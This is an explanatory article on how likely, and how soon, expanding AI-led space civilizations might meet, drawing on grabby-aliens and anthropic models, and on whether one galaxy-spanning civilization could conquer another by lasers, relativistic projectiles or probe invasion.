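# Conflict between expanding AI-led civilizations at first contact

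## What would a meeting between expanding AI-led civilizations be?

In writing on the far future, an expanding civilization is one that settles space at a large fraction of the speed of light and visibly changes the regions it controls. The economist Robin Hanson calls such civilizations "grabby". An expanding civilization is AI-led if AI systems make its main decisions, whether or not they pursue the aims of the beings who built them. Nobody has observed an expanding civilization, but if settling other galaxies is feasible and technological life starts in more than one place, two such civilizations may eventually meet.

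Suppose two species arise on planets 400 million light years apart and build advanced AI at about the same time. The AI systems take charge and begin to settle galaxies in every direction at half the speed of light. After some 390 million years, the two frontiers are 9 million light years apart, between three and four times the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda. Each side has watched the other's galaxies change for more than 100 million years. One side then sends a greeting from its frontier. The gap keeps closing while the message crosses it, so the greeting arrives after 6 million years, with 3 million light years left between the frontiers, and the answer comes back 2 million years later, with 1 million left. (These figures ignore the expansion of the universe.) The two home planets are nearly 200 million light years behind the frontiers, so anyone still living there will hear of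 the greeting long after the frontiers have met.

First contact is the period from when one side detects the other to when they first deal with each other. In this case it lasts well over 100 million years, and both sides spend nearly all of that time observing.

### Why AI would lead the expansion

Weight is much of the reason to expect AI probes rather than crewed ships. A ship carrying human couples, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tons. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which examines how to send a probe to every reachable galaxy, describes a design with a payload of 30 grams, including the AI and manipulator arms. The probe lands on an asteroid or planet and uses local material to build what it needs, including more copies of itself. This is called a self-replicating probe, or a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician who first worked on such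 machines. Armstrong and Sandberg compare it to an acorn, which can weigh a single gram and grows into a tree that produces more acorns.

The payload must carry fuel to brake on arrival, so a heavier payload needs more fuel. With an antimatter rocket, the 30-gram machine leaves home as a 5-kilogram package at 99% of light speed. With a fission rocket, the package weighs 35 tons and travels at half light speed. Launching these probes at every reachable galaxy takes at most about six hours of the Sun's output. With a 500-ton payload, it takes up to 11,400 years of that output. A patient civilization could collect that much energy, but a rival with lighter probes would have left long before. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and the dust between galaxies the weakest.

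Long travel times also favour machines. Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, notes that a mind running on a computer has no body to feed on the way. Software is also easy to copy. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, observes that a population of software minds can scout and settle in one mission on one ship, so settlement can spread about as fast as exploration.

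An AI-led civilization could plausibly keep uniform goals as it expands, but nobody has shown that this is guaranteed. Hanson argued earlier that settlers who hop from star to star would evolve, over many generations of colonies, towards fast and wasteful growth. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that a civilization able to launch at every galaxy at once needs only about two rounds of copying to reach every star, which leaves little opportunity for its goals to drift. But Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes an old worry that errors will creep into the probes' programming over the aeons and produce destructive offspring, and Hanson, in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, expects distant colonies to be very hard to control.

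Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that advanced civilizations might refuse to launch such probes, because unconstrained replicators could infect the galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) calls this an important objection. The simulations in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) end with artificial intelligence characterizing the universe in virtually every run, but they do not settle the objection because they start from a species that has already decided to send out self-replicating AI.

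The usual argument for expecting expansion is that preventing it would require everyone to hold back, without exception. Armstrong and Sandberg list several motives that could lead a group to expand. Some groups would simply want to settle space, and others would want to escape a dominant power at home. A government might send "police probes" ahead to stop such groups. A civilization might also spread out as insurance against disaster, or take the universe only so that nobody else can. The last motive matters for first contact because two civilizations that meet might both have expanded out of fear of such a meeting.

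### Scale, and the slowness of news

The Kardashev scale ranks civilizations by the energy they use. A type I civilization uses the energy of a planet, type II that of a star (about 4 × 10²⁶ watts for the Sun), and type III that of a whole galaxy of perhaps a hundred billion stars. Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion of life*, argues that a type III civilization has already shown the ability and inclination needed to expand further. He expects a good share of them to keep spreading from galaxy to galaxy until they meet others doing the same.

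No government could run an expanding interstellar civilization from a capital. News and orders cannot travel faster than light, so the centre's information about the frontier is always out of date. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg says that on the very largest scales, cosmic expansion prevents even a light signal from reaching the rest of one's own civilization with news of a war.

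Dave Lindbergh, a reader commenting on a post of Hanson's at Overcoming Bias, pointed out that when two huge spheres of settlement touch, the ring of contact initially spreads faster than light. Settlers at one point on the ring cannot warn settlers at another, so every contact is a first contact. The meeting is therefore an enormous number of local meetings, and the AI systems at each one act on whatever goals and habits they brought with them.

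Hanson (2022) points out in *An Alien War Nightmare* that if the parts of a civilization get on no better with one another than with strangers, the border between two civilizations has no special importance, and each locality is equally wary of all its neighbours. The border becomes dangerous if shared origin lets each side cooperate better internally than with the other. Faithful copying, which makes AI systems good settlers, would tend to produce that condition by keeping their goals uniform.

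### Some terms from game theory

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is by a player's own standards. A civilization that cares only about how many galaxies it holds, and ends up with 60, has a payoff of 60. A game is *zero-sum* if whatever one side gains the other loses, as when two civilizations divide 100 galaxies that nothing can damage. It is *positive-sum* if the players can increase their combined payoff, as when a fight over 100 galaxies would ruin 40 of them and a deal would prevent that.

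A *credible commitment* is a promise or threat that others have reason to believe, because its maker will either want to keep it when the time comes or be unable to break it. A civilization that launches armed probes it cannot recall has committed itself to whatever those probes do.

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices where no player gains by changing only their own. If everyone drives on the right, for example, nobody does better by switching to the left. When a game has two equilibria, it helps to ask which choice is *risk-dominant*, meaning that it does better if the other side is equally likely to make either move. Suppose each civilization must decide whether to arm its frontier before it knows what the other has done. The payoffs below are invented, with the row player's first.

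| | Other side stays unarmed | Other side arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay unarmed** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **Arm** | 8, 0 | 6, 6 |

If both civilizations are unarmed, or both are armed, neither gains by switching alone. Both would prefer that neither be armed. But if the other side is equally likely to arm or not, staying unarmed has an average payoff of 5 and arming has an average payoff of 7. Arming is therefore the risk-dominant choice, and two civilizations with no quarrel could both spend resources on weapons.

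### Four ways that contact can end

The two sides may avoid each other if one of them stops short, hides or leaves. Armstrong and Sandberg think that a civilization could settle the cosmos discreetly, and that a fleeing group could head for the edge of the reachable universe too fast for anyone to catch. Avoidance is harder for civilizations that transform every galaxy they reach, because they are conspicuous and the empty space between them is shrinking.

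Two civilizations that meet may reach a settlement, a division that both accept, with or without a treaty. In *War in Space*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin (2026) expects a stable patchwork in which each galaxy stays with whoever settled it first, because conquest would use more resources than it gained. A civilization that objected to its neighbour's behaviour could probably change it with fewer resources through negotiation or trade than through war. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hanson describes a sociable version of this, a community of expanding civilizations in which each hears about, or even meets, thousands of others.

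A third possibility is that one civilization takes another's territory by threat, without any fighting. In Hanson's nightmare, one civilization taxes its interior more heavily than its neighbour does and builds up resources at the border until the weaker side sees that it would lose and flees or surrenders. If the stronger side could keep advancing this way at 2% of the speed of light, it might take everything its neighbour has in the roughly hundred billion years before dark energy cuts galaxy clusters off from one another. For this to happen, military resources must move fast and cheaply, which Hanson doubts, and defence must not have too great an advantage. The losing civilization's government must also be too weak to stop its own border from giving way.

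If one civilization threatens another and the target refuses its demand, the threatener must either carry out the threat, at some loss to itself, or back down. The boundary between threats and settlement is blurry, since any weaker party that accepts a border considers what it would lose in a war, but a threat adds a specific harm for refusing.

The last possibility is war, in which one side tries to take or destroy by force what the other holds. As an example of a motive, Sandberg describes a civilization that cares only about reducing suffering and borders one that causes a great deal of it. Hanson adds that where three civilizations meet, two can gain by allying against the third.

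Civilizations can lose a lot even if they meet peacefully. Hanson's civilizations have to decide how seriously to take the threat from their neighbours long before they know anything about them, and may use much of what they own to prepare. If two well-prepared civilizations then meet and reach a settlement, most of those resources may have been wasted.

### From killer probes to AI strategy

The subject grew out of the question of why we have found no sign of other civilizations. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart calculated that a civilization travelling at a tenth of light speed could cross the whole galaxy in as little as 650,000 years, and he took the absence of visitors as evidence that the galaxy has no other civilizations. Frank Tipler strengthened the argument in 1980 by adding self-replicating probes to it. *The Great Silence* (Brin, 1983) then surveyed the competing explanations,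 starting from the expectation that space-faring species "or their machine surrogates" should be all over the galaxy.

One explanation in Brin's survey was "deadly probes". According to a lecturer's summary, *The 'Great Silence'*, if one species in 10,000 is paranoid enough to send out machines that kill, every other species dies soon after it discovers radio. In *Xenology*, Brin credits earlier fiction for the idea, citing Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers and a variant by Gregory Benford. Armstrong and Sandberg later found a weakness in it. Probes take so few resources to make that a killer civilization could put them everywhere and would miss almost no one, so humanity's survival is evidence against the idea.

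In killer-probe scenarios, probes exterminate civilizations that can't defend themselves. Hanson's 2022 essay instead considers meetings between equals, assuming that any civilization a few million years into its expansion has nearly the best technology possible. In such meetings, bargaining matters as much as weapons. Work has also continued on the older puzzle of why we see no aliens. Kipping's *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) extends Hart and Tipler's reasoning from one galaxy to the universe.

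Work on AI strategy also addresses the topic. Bostrom's draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) suggests that advanced civilizations elsewhere may have their own norms, and that humans have both moral and selfish reasons to build superintelligence that would be a good "cosmic citizen". A 2026 reply, *What can we say about the cosmic host?*, objects that this assumes a lot about what aliens and advanced AI systems want and how far their thinking would converge. Almost everything written about first contact makes similar assumptions.

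### What the practical question depends on

Whether any of this should affect what people do about AI now depends on a chain of four claims.

Conflict at first contact requires a meeting, which will not happen if Earth's descendants stay at home, or if expanding civilizations are so rare that cosmic expansion separates them first. Hanson guesses that humanity's first meeting will come in about a billion years.

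Conflict has to be likely enough to worry about. A strong advantage for defenders would rule out most conquest, but civilizations could still threaten to harm each other, since that doesn't require conquest.

A conflict matters at this scale only if it destroys a large share of what a civilization holds. A border war that ruins a thousand galaxies would be a catastrophe by any ordinary measure, but a civilization with a hundred million galaxies would lose at most 0.001% of them.

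Present work on AI also has to change the odds of conflict. Its effects on how AI systems bargain, make commitments and respond to threats would have to last through a very long period of copying and self-revision, and still make a difference where the civilizations meet.

The probabilities of these claims multiply. If each claim has a 1 in 2 chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 1 in 16. If the claim about present work has only a 1 in 100 chance, the total drops to 1 in 800. A large enough loss can make even that chance worth attention, but not if any of the claims has zero probability. The claims are also not independent. If defenders have a lasting advantage, conquest becomes unlikely, but whoever first settles a region may then keep it permanently, as Wiblin and Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* both point out. Decisions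 about AI in the next few decades would then matter more, for reasons that have little to do with war.

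## How likely is such a meeting, and when would it happen?

Whether Earth's descendants ever meet another expanding civilization depends mostly on how far away the nearest one starts. Astronomers can't measure that distance, because nobody has found such a civilization. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tried to infer it from the history of life on Earth, when humans appeared, and the absence of visible alien civilizations. They estimate that our descendants, if they expand, could meet another civilization in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Other researchers conclude from much the same evidence that we will probably never meet anyone.

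### Hard steps

The estimate starts from a model that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Before a planet can produce a technological species, it must go through several steps, such as the origin of life and the appearance of complex life. A step is "hard" if it would usually take far longer than the planet stays habitable. A few planets get through all their hard steps by chance, but most never do.

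A planet's chance of completing all the hard steps grows roughly as Tⁿ, where T is the time available and n is the number of hard steps. With one step, doubling the time roughly doubles the chance. With six, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64, and ten times as much time multiplies it by a million. Cancer researchers use the same model because a human cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to turn cancerous.

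On planets that succeed, each hard step takes about the same time on average, however difficult it is, so gaps in Earth's history are a clue to n. Earth should be habitable for about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared after roughly 0.4 billion years, and about 1.1 billion remain. Earth has had about four hard steps if the typical gap is 1.1 billion years, and about twelve if it is 0.4 billion. This is thin evidence, and much depends on n. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle value and consider anything from three to twelve plausible.

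### An early arrival and an empty sky

The power law makes humanity look surprisingly early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly 2,000 times longer. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is about a million times as likely as Earth to produce a species like ours. Nearly all advanced life should therefore appear long after today, around small, long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of it would appear after us, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

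They explain this by arguing that if expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe and prevent new ones from arising in the regions they hold, then any species that sees an empty sky must have evolved early.

In one model, civilizations start at random places. The chance that one has started in a given region by time t grows as (t/k)ⁿ, where k is a timescale that determines how common civilizations are. Each civilization expands in every direction at the same speed until it meets a neighbour. The model's only parameters are n, k and the expansion speed.

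The value of k is estimated by treating humanity as a typical example of a species that might soon start to expand. If k were very short, most civilizations would have started long before us, and if it were very long, we would be extremely early. Today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, therefore fixes the rate at which civilizations start to within about a factor of two. The date counts as evidence even if humans never leave the solar system.

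We can estimate how fast these civilizations expand from the fact that we see none of them. The model implies that they already hold 40–50% of the universe. If they spread slowly, we would see many of their territories, most of them looking much larger than the full Moon. But a frontier moving at close to the speed of light would reach observers soon after they first saw it, so most species that looked would see nothing, as we do. Speeds below a third of light speed fit poorly with an empty sky, and the authors conclude that expansion is faster than half light speed.

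With these values, each civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the galaxy density in the paper, that means one civilization per cube of space between about 0.4 and 2.5 billion light years on a side. (The count includes a great many small galaxies. The Milky Way has as many stars as a thousand average ones.)

With six hard steps and expansion at half light speed, the middle half of civilizations first meet a neighbour between 0.5 and 2.2 billion years after they start. With twelve steps and expansion at three-quarters of light speed, the range is 0.2 to 0.9 billion years. The six-step case fits our situation less well, because at least three-quarters of its civilizations can already see a neighbour when they start, and we see none.

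The model is least reliable when humanity is among the first civilizations to appear, because the power law fits worst in those cases. They also have the longest waits before a meeting.

### Models that do without hard steps

Hanson's group built on earlier work by the physicist S. Jay Olson, who replaces the power law with a more detailed account of when civilizations appear. In his calculation, the share of space that nobody has reached is e^(−X), where X is the average number of civilizations that started early enough, and near enough, to have reached a given place by now. About 37% of space is still unreached if X is 1, and less than 0.01% if X is 10.

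Olson finds in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* that any such civilizations we could see would be very far away, in clusters of galaxies whose edges expand at a moderate fraction of the speed of light. His model also allows for there being none. Olson (2017), in *Life-hostile conditions in the early universe can increase the present-day odds*, adds that a more dangerous early universe could make visible life more likely today, because early civilizations would otherwise have taken over places where later life could have begun.

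Kipping's *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* uses the same formula with as few assumptions as possible. It assumes that each galaxy has a small, constant chance of launching self-spreading probes. If launches became possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and the probes travel at a tenth of light speed, half the universe would be full by now if one galaxy in a million had launched them. For probes near light speed, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. Ten times as many launches would leave only 0.1% of space free, because the free share falls exponentially with the number of launches.

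The empty sky sets an upper limit on how common expanding civilizations can be, but no lower limit, because it is also consistent with a launch rate of zero.

Kipping also objects that Hanson's model depends on hard steps, an idea that Mills and colleagues challenged in 2025. If their challenge succeeds, the steep power law loses its justification and humanity may not be early. Expanding civilizations could still exist, but we would lose the main reason Hanson and colleagues give for believing in them.

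### The case for being alone

The usual reason to expect aliens is the large number of planets. The Drake equation estimates how many civilizations exist by multiplying factors such as the number of stars, the share of them with planets and the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that it is a mistake to enter a single best guess for each factor when some of the factors are uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

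Suppose, with invented numbers, that the observable universe has 10²⁰ suitable planets, and that the chance of a civilization on each is equally likely to be 1 in 10¹⁰ or 1 in 10³⁰. The average number of civilizations is then about 5 billion, yet there is a 50% chance that we are alone. Sandberg and colleagues use realistic ranges for the factors that determine the number of civilizations, and find a substantial probability that no other intelligent life exists in the observable universe. Sandberg's popular summary of the paper adds that the probability of little or no alien life is large even with the optimistic estimates in the existing literature.

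They draw no special conclusion from our existence in their calculation. Whether they should is a question of *anthropic reasoning*, the study of what observers can infer from their own existence. Much of the disagreement about meetings comes from two rival rules. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random pick from the observers who actually exist, usually within some chosen group. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who might have existed, so you give more weight to hypotheses under which more observers like you exist.

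Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, shows how much the self-indication assumption changes estimates of how common civilizations are. Suppose civilizations appear either once per 10²⁰ stars or once per 10³⁰ stars, and both seem equally likely at first. The first hypothesis contains 10 billion times as many civilizations like ours, so the assumption makes it 10 billion times as likely. It would favor one per 10¹⁰ stars even more, but the observable universe would then have produced about a trillion civilizations, and at least one would almost certainly have reached us. The assumption therefore favors roughly the highest density consistent with our seeing no other civilizations. On average, probes from Earth would find 95% of the universe they can reach already occupied.

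Finnveden prefers *anthropic decision theory*, in which you give crowded worlds more weight in your decisions because more copies of you are making the same choice there, but neighbours don't become more probable. Someone who wants to maximize total value would still act as if neighbours were more probable.

Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) compares the self-indication and self-sampling assumptions, starting from premises similar to those of Sandberg and colleagues. Under the self-indication assumption, many expanding civilizations almost certainly lie in the part of the universe that we could ever affect, while under the self-sampling assumption there is about an 85% chance that none do. Hanson and colleagues implicitly use a version of the self-sampling assumption, and Cook suspects an error in their paper.

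The self-sampling result depends heavily on whether planets of small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. Self-sampling favours scenarios in which humanity is a typical civilization. We could be typical because expanding civilizations set a deadline for others to appear, as Hanson proposes, or because the planets of long-lived stars are barren and few later species ever appear. Planets of small stars face special problems, such as flares and having one side always turned to the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that ruling these planets out assumes life must follow a path like Earth's, and that many of the problems would hardly matter on ocean worlds. If Cook assumes that long-lived stars certainly can support advanced life, the result reverses and neighbours become likely. Better telescopes might help resolve this part of the dispute.

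Giving equal weight to both of Cook's results puts the chance of expanding neighbours a little below 60%, but that figure mostly reflects the choice of weights. Toby Ord, quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), thinks it "more likely that we are alone in the affectable universe", though he considers neighbours quite plausible.

Even if we have neighbours, our descendants may not be the ones to meet them. The self-indication assumption makes neighbours nearly certain, but it also makes it more likely that humanity never expands. It favours worlds where few civilizations expand, because those worlds leave more room for observers like us. In the simulated world that best fits Cook's evidence, only about 2.5% of civilizations like ours go on to expand.

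### Galaxies that no probe can reach

Even if another civilization exists, it may be too far away to meet, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Suppose that the distances between far-off galaxies double at regular intervals. A probe moving at constant speed would then pass half as many galaxies in each interval as in the one before. If it passed 100 in the first interval, it would pass 50 in the second and 25 in the third, and the total would never exceed 200, however long it travelled.

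Finnveden estimates that probes leaving Earth now at 80% of light speed could reach galaxies that are currently about 10 billion light years away, if they stop occasionally to regain speed. A civilization that started 5 billion years ago could have reached 2.7 times as much space as we can, and one that starts 10 billion years from now will reach only 15% as much as we can. One that starts after dark energy has separated the groups of galaxies will be limited to its own group, which in our case has a bit more than 50 galaxies.

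Two civilizations that start expanding now at that speed can therefore meet only if they begin within about 20 billion light years of each other. A sphere of that radius is about 8% of the observable universe. If there were on average one other civilization per observable universe, the chance of a meeting would also be around 8%, so other civilizations could exist in the observable universe without our ever meeting one.

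The accelerating expansion of the universe limits how far a civilization can travel, but this hardly matters at the spacing that Hanson and colleagues estimate, because the nearest neighbour would be well within reach. Their model can't show how often civilizations would fail to meet, though, because it approximates cosmic expansion with a formula that leaves out the recent acceleration. In a universe that followed this formula, a traveller moving at a constant speed would eventually reach every galaxy.

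### How much warning would each side have?

Suppose two civilizations start at the same moment, one billion light years apart, and expand towards each other at the same speed. Ignoring cosmic expansion, their frontiers meet after D/(2v) years, where D is the distance in light years and v is the speed as a fraction of light speed. Light from each origin reaches the other side's frontier after D/(1+v) years, so each frontier's warning time is the difference between these two numbers.

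| Speed of both frontiers | Frontiers meet after (million years) | Each frontier first sees the other's origin after (million years) | Warning (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 of light speed | 1,000 | 667 | 333 |
| 0.75 | 667 | 571 | 95 |
| 0.9 | 556 | 526 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 505 | 503 | 2.5 |

The warning time is proportional to the distance, so at 0.4 billion light years and 90% of light speed it is about 12 million years. This estimate holds only if a civilization is visible from the moment it starts. If expanding civilizations exist, the empty sky is evidence that they expand fast, so the shorter warnings are more realistic.

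Even 2.5 million years is a long time to build things, but a civilization can get only some of what it builds to the border before the meeting. Ships that set out from behind the frontier at the frontier's own speed never catch up with it, so they arrive too late. Unless a civilization has faster ships in reserve, it must prepare with what its frontier carries and what it can build from the last galaxies it settles. The region containing those galaxies is 167 million light years deep if the frontier moves at half light speed, and 26 million if it moves at 0.9 of light speed.

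The home planets are far behind the frontiers and can't help much either. If the frontiers expand at 0.9 of light speed, light from each civilization's origin reaches the other's home planet 444 million years after the frontiers meet.

If one civilization starts expanding earlier, the younger one gets more warning, because the light from its older neighbour has been travelling for longer. With expansion at half light speed and a head start of 300 million years, the older civilization has 283 million years of warning and the younger one has 383 million. The younger civilization has more time to decide how to respond, though it has less territory.

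Fast expansion leaves even less room for negotiation than one would expect from the number of years available. If both civilizations expand at half the speed of light, each message takes two-thirds of the time remaining before they meet, so they can exchange only eleven messages in total between first sight and the point when a thousand years remain.

If both civilizations expand at 0.9 of light speed, each message uses up eighteen-nineteenths of the time left before they meet. A greeting sent at first sight takes almost 28 million of the 29 million years, and the answer arrives with about 80,000 years left. Only a greeting, an answer and one reply can arrive before the last thousand years. To agree on a border in that time, each civilization would need to put a complete proposal in its first message, before hearing from the other side.

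## Could one galaxy-spanning civilization conquer another?

In a November 2025 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge imagines a war between two civilizations, one controlling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Both have reached the limits of technology, and nothing travels faster than light. The offence-defence balance compares the resources an attacker needs to destroy or take something with those the defender needs to keep it. Millidge concludes that it favours the defender, provided the defender has prepared.

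Millidge warns that he is not a physicist, and some of his numbers are wrong. Wiblin retells the analysis in *War in Space* and repeats one of the errors, so the two accounts count as one piece of evidence.

### Lasers

A galaxy-spanning civilization would probably surround many of its stars with Dyson spheres, swarms of collectors that capture a star's light. In Millidge's scenario, the attacker uses them to power lasers and focuses 10³⁵ watts on a spot a few hundred kilometres across. This is the output of about 250 million Suns, less than 1% of the stars in a large galaxy. The target gets no warning, because no signal can travel faster than the laser light. Building the lasers wouldn't reveal a plan to attack either, since a peaceful civilization might use the same equipment to send power between stars.

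Blowing the Earth apart takes roughly 10³² joules, which this laser would deliver in a thousandth of a second. Millidge says ten microseconds and Wiblin says a few microseconds, but the argument doesn't depend on which estimate is right.

The size of the laser is a bigger problem. Light spreads as it travels, making a spot with a radius of about 1.22 λL/D, where λ is the wavelength, L is the distance and D is the width of the laser's aperture. Focusing near-infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre onto a spot 300 kilometres in radius at 2.5 million light years requires an aperture nearly 100 million kilometres wide, about two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge suggests an aperture thousands of kilometres wide. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous web critique, points out the mistake, but its own figure is too large by a factor of a thousand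 or more.

A Dyson sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit could hold an aperture of the right size, so the weapon is still possible in principle. Much smaller apertures would also be deadly. Beams from apertures 5,000 kilometres wide would spread over a spot about eight times as wide as the Sun, but every square metre of it would receive several hundred billion times the power of sunlight on Earth.

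Aiming limits these weapons far more than focusing does. A gunner in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the gunner's information is 5 million years old when the beam hits. If a space habitat changes its speed by one metre per second soon after the light the gunner sees has left it, it will be more than 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance from where the gunner expects it. Hanson made the same point in *An Alien War Nightmare*, reposted in the collection *Our Future*. He expects civilizations to keep anything valuable in unpredictable places and to stay away from stars that an enemy might be able to blow up.

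Planets, Dyson spheres and anything built around the black hole at a galaxy's centre are much easier targets, because their paths are predictable. Stars are hard but not impossible to move. In one method Sandberg described to Wiblin, thin foil hanging over one side of a star reflects its light in one direction, and the star slowly drifts the other way. This would shift a star like the Sun by roughly half a light year in 5 million years.

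An attacker who can't aim at individual habitats could try to burn everything. The Milky Way's disc has a face-on area of about 7 × 10⁴¹ square metres. If a metre of ice shields every habitat, and boiling it away takes about 3 billion joules per square metre, an attacker using 10³⁵ watts would need about 600 million years to sweep the whole disc. With the full output of a hundred billion Suns, it would need only 1.5 million years. That is a small part of a galaxy's lifetime, so scattering the habitats is not enough by itself against an attacker willing to devote all its power to the sweep. A kilometre of ice would raise the time at that higher power to 1.5 billion years. Radiators and telescopes have to stay outside the ice, but the defender could rebuild them.

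Millidge also suggests hiding important equipment behind a large black hole. The anonymous critique is right that this is a poor shelter, because the hole's gravity bends passing light and focuses it along the line directly behind the hole.

### Fast projectiles

The second weapon is a solid object travelling at close to the speed of light, usually called a relativistic kill vehicle. It needs no explosive because a 1-kilogram projectile at 90% of light speed carries about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy, equivalent to about 28 million tons of TNT. With perfect efficiency, the power behind Millidge's laser could launch nearly a quintillion such projectiles every second.

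Unlike light, projectiles can change course. They could survey the enemy galaxy during the last tens of thousands of years of their flight, choose targets and steer towards them until impact, so a habitat couldn't escape just by moving around.

Projectiles arrive later than the light that reveals them. The table gives the energy of a 1-kilogram projectile and how much warning the defender gets if it sees the launch from 2.5 million light years away or first notices the projectile one light year away.

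| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Energy (joules) | Warning from launch | Warning from one light year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 2.5 million years | 1 year |
| 0.9 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 278,000 years | 41 days |
| 0.99 | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ | 25,000 years | 3.7 days |
| 0.999 | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 2,500 years | 9 hours |

Millidge and Wiblin base their warning times on projectiles travelling at 0.9 times the speed of light. An attacker who raised the speed to 0.999 would use about 16 times as much energy per projectile and cut the warning time by a factor of more than 100. Surprise is therefore easier to achieve than their accounts suggest.

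The defender may or may not notice the projectiles early. The attacker can keep them cold and dark, and other activity in a busy galaxy might hide the launches. But hardly anything natural between galaxies moves so fast. The thin gas and dust around the target galaxy would also make the projectiles glow, and the defender could scatter more dust along the likely routes. A one-milligram grain would hit a projectile moving at 0.9 of light speed with the energy of about 28 tons of TNT.

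The defender only needs to make a projectile miss, not absorb its energy. Suppose that a defensive station one light year from the target has already destroyed the projectile's steering. A sideways push of 3 centimetres per second would then make it miss by 1,000 kilometres. Even if the station pushes with light pressure alone, only about 20 million joules of light must hit a 1-kilogram projectile. That is roughly the energy in half a litre of petrol, and about one six-billionth of the energy the attacker used to launch it.

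The defender does much worse at the last moment. If a habitat first sees the projectile one light-hour away, the projectile is following close behind that light and will hit in less than seven minutes. The habitat can fire back at once, but by the time its beam arrives, the image it aimed at is more than an hour old. A projectile that makes small random turns can dodge the beam, just as habitats avoid lasers from another galaxy.

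The defender has an energy advantage, but it depends on having a great many stations far out along the approaches, because each can shoot accurately only at fairly close targets. Millidge expects an attacker to target these stations and sensors first, in waves timed to overwhelm them.

### Invasion

To take possession of a galaxy, an attacker must land ships there as well as destroy its defences, and the ships must slow down before they can land. A ship that brakes with a rocket has to carry its braking fuel all the way and point its exhaust at the defenders, possibly for thousands of years, which could reveal the attack. A magnetic sail, which brakes by dragging on the thin gas between galaxies, needs no fuel, but the drag gives off radiation that a watchful defender could see.

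These difficulties are greatest for large ships, so an invader might instead send something like Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram probes. A probe that small takes far less energy to brake, so it would be much harder to spot. Millidge expects an invasion to consist of such probes, arriving after a long bombardment and growing in the wreckage. Once the probes had built lasers inside the galaxy, they could fire at targets hundreds or thousands of light years away, using much more recent information than attackers firing from Andromeda would have.

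The probes would still face serious obstacles. The defender has had millions of years to claim the useful material, and a probe that starts to build gives off heat that the defender could detect. The probe's reinforcements are millions of years away, while the defender's are perhaps centuries or decades away.

### Preparing for an attack

Millidge's ideal defender dismantles its stars (starlifting) and uses the hydrogen to fuel fusion reactors in billions of habitats. The habitats change course at random every few thousand years, so attacking them would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". The defender also keeps spare factories switched off and cold in obscure orbits, and stores copies of its minds in many places. Its sensors cover the galaxy and the space around it, with enough duplicates to keep working after heavy losses.

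The defender also keeps weapons for retaliation. Light from the damage takes 2.5 million years to get back to Andromeda, so if the defender fires as soon as it is hit, its counterattack can arrive with the first images of the attack. The attacker has to keep fighting for 5 million years without knowing whether its opening strike worked, and may be under fire from then on.

These defenses make a civilization less efficient even if no attack ever comes. A mind packed into a small space can think faster than one spread over moving habitats, because its parts exchange messages more quickly. In Millidge's view, Dyson spheres also make better use of a star than starlifting does. If the most efficient structures are the easiest to destroy, a civilization that wants to be safe has to give them up permanently, because a laser attack gives no warning that would let it scatter in time.

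### Does the conclusion survive?

Millidge thinks that an attacker would use up more resources in a war against a prepared equal than it could gain by taking the galaxy. On this view, even an AI that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible would make more by staying at home. He allows two main exceptions. A young or careless civilization that clusters around its stars could lose most of what it has in one surprise attack. And an attacker that hates its neighbour, or values destruction for its own sake, might accept the losses and keep up the bombardment indefinitely.

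Earth is an extreme example of a careless defender, because everyone lives on one planet with a predictable orbit, and a nearby galaxy-spanning civilization could have detected life here hundreds of millions of years ago. Nobody has fired on us, which Wiblin takes as good evidence that no galaxy-spanning civilization with genocidal aims exists near our galaxy.

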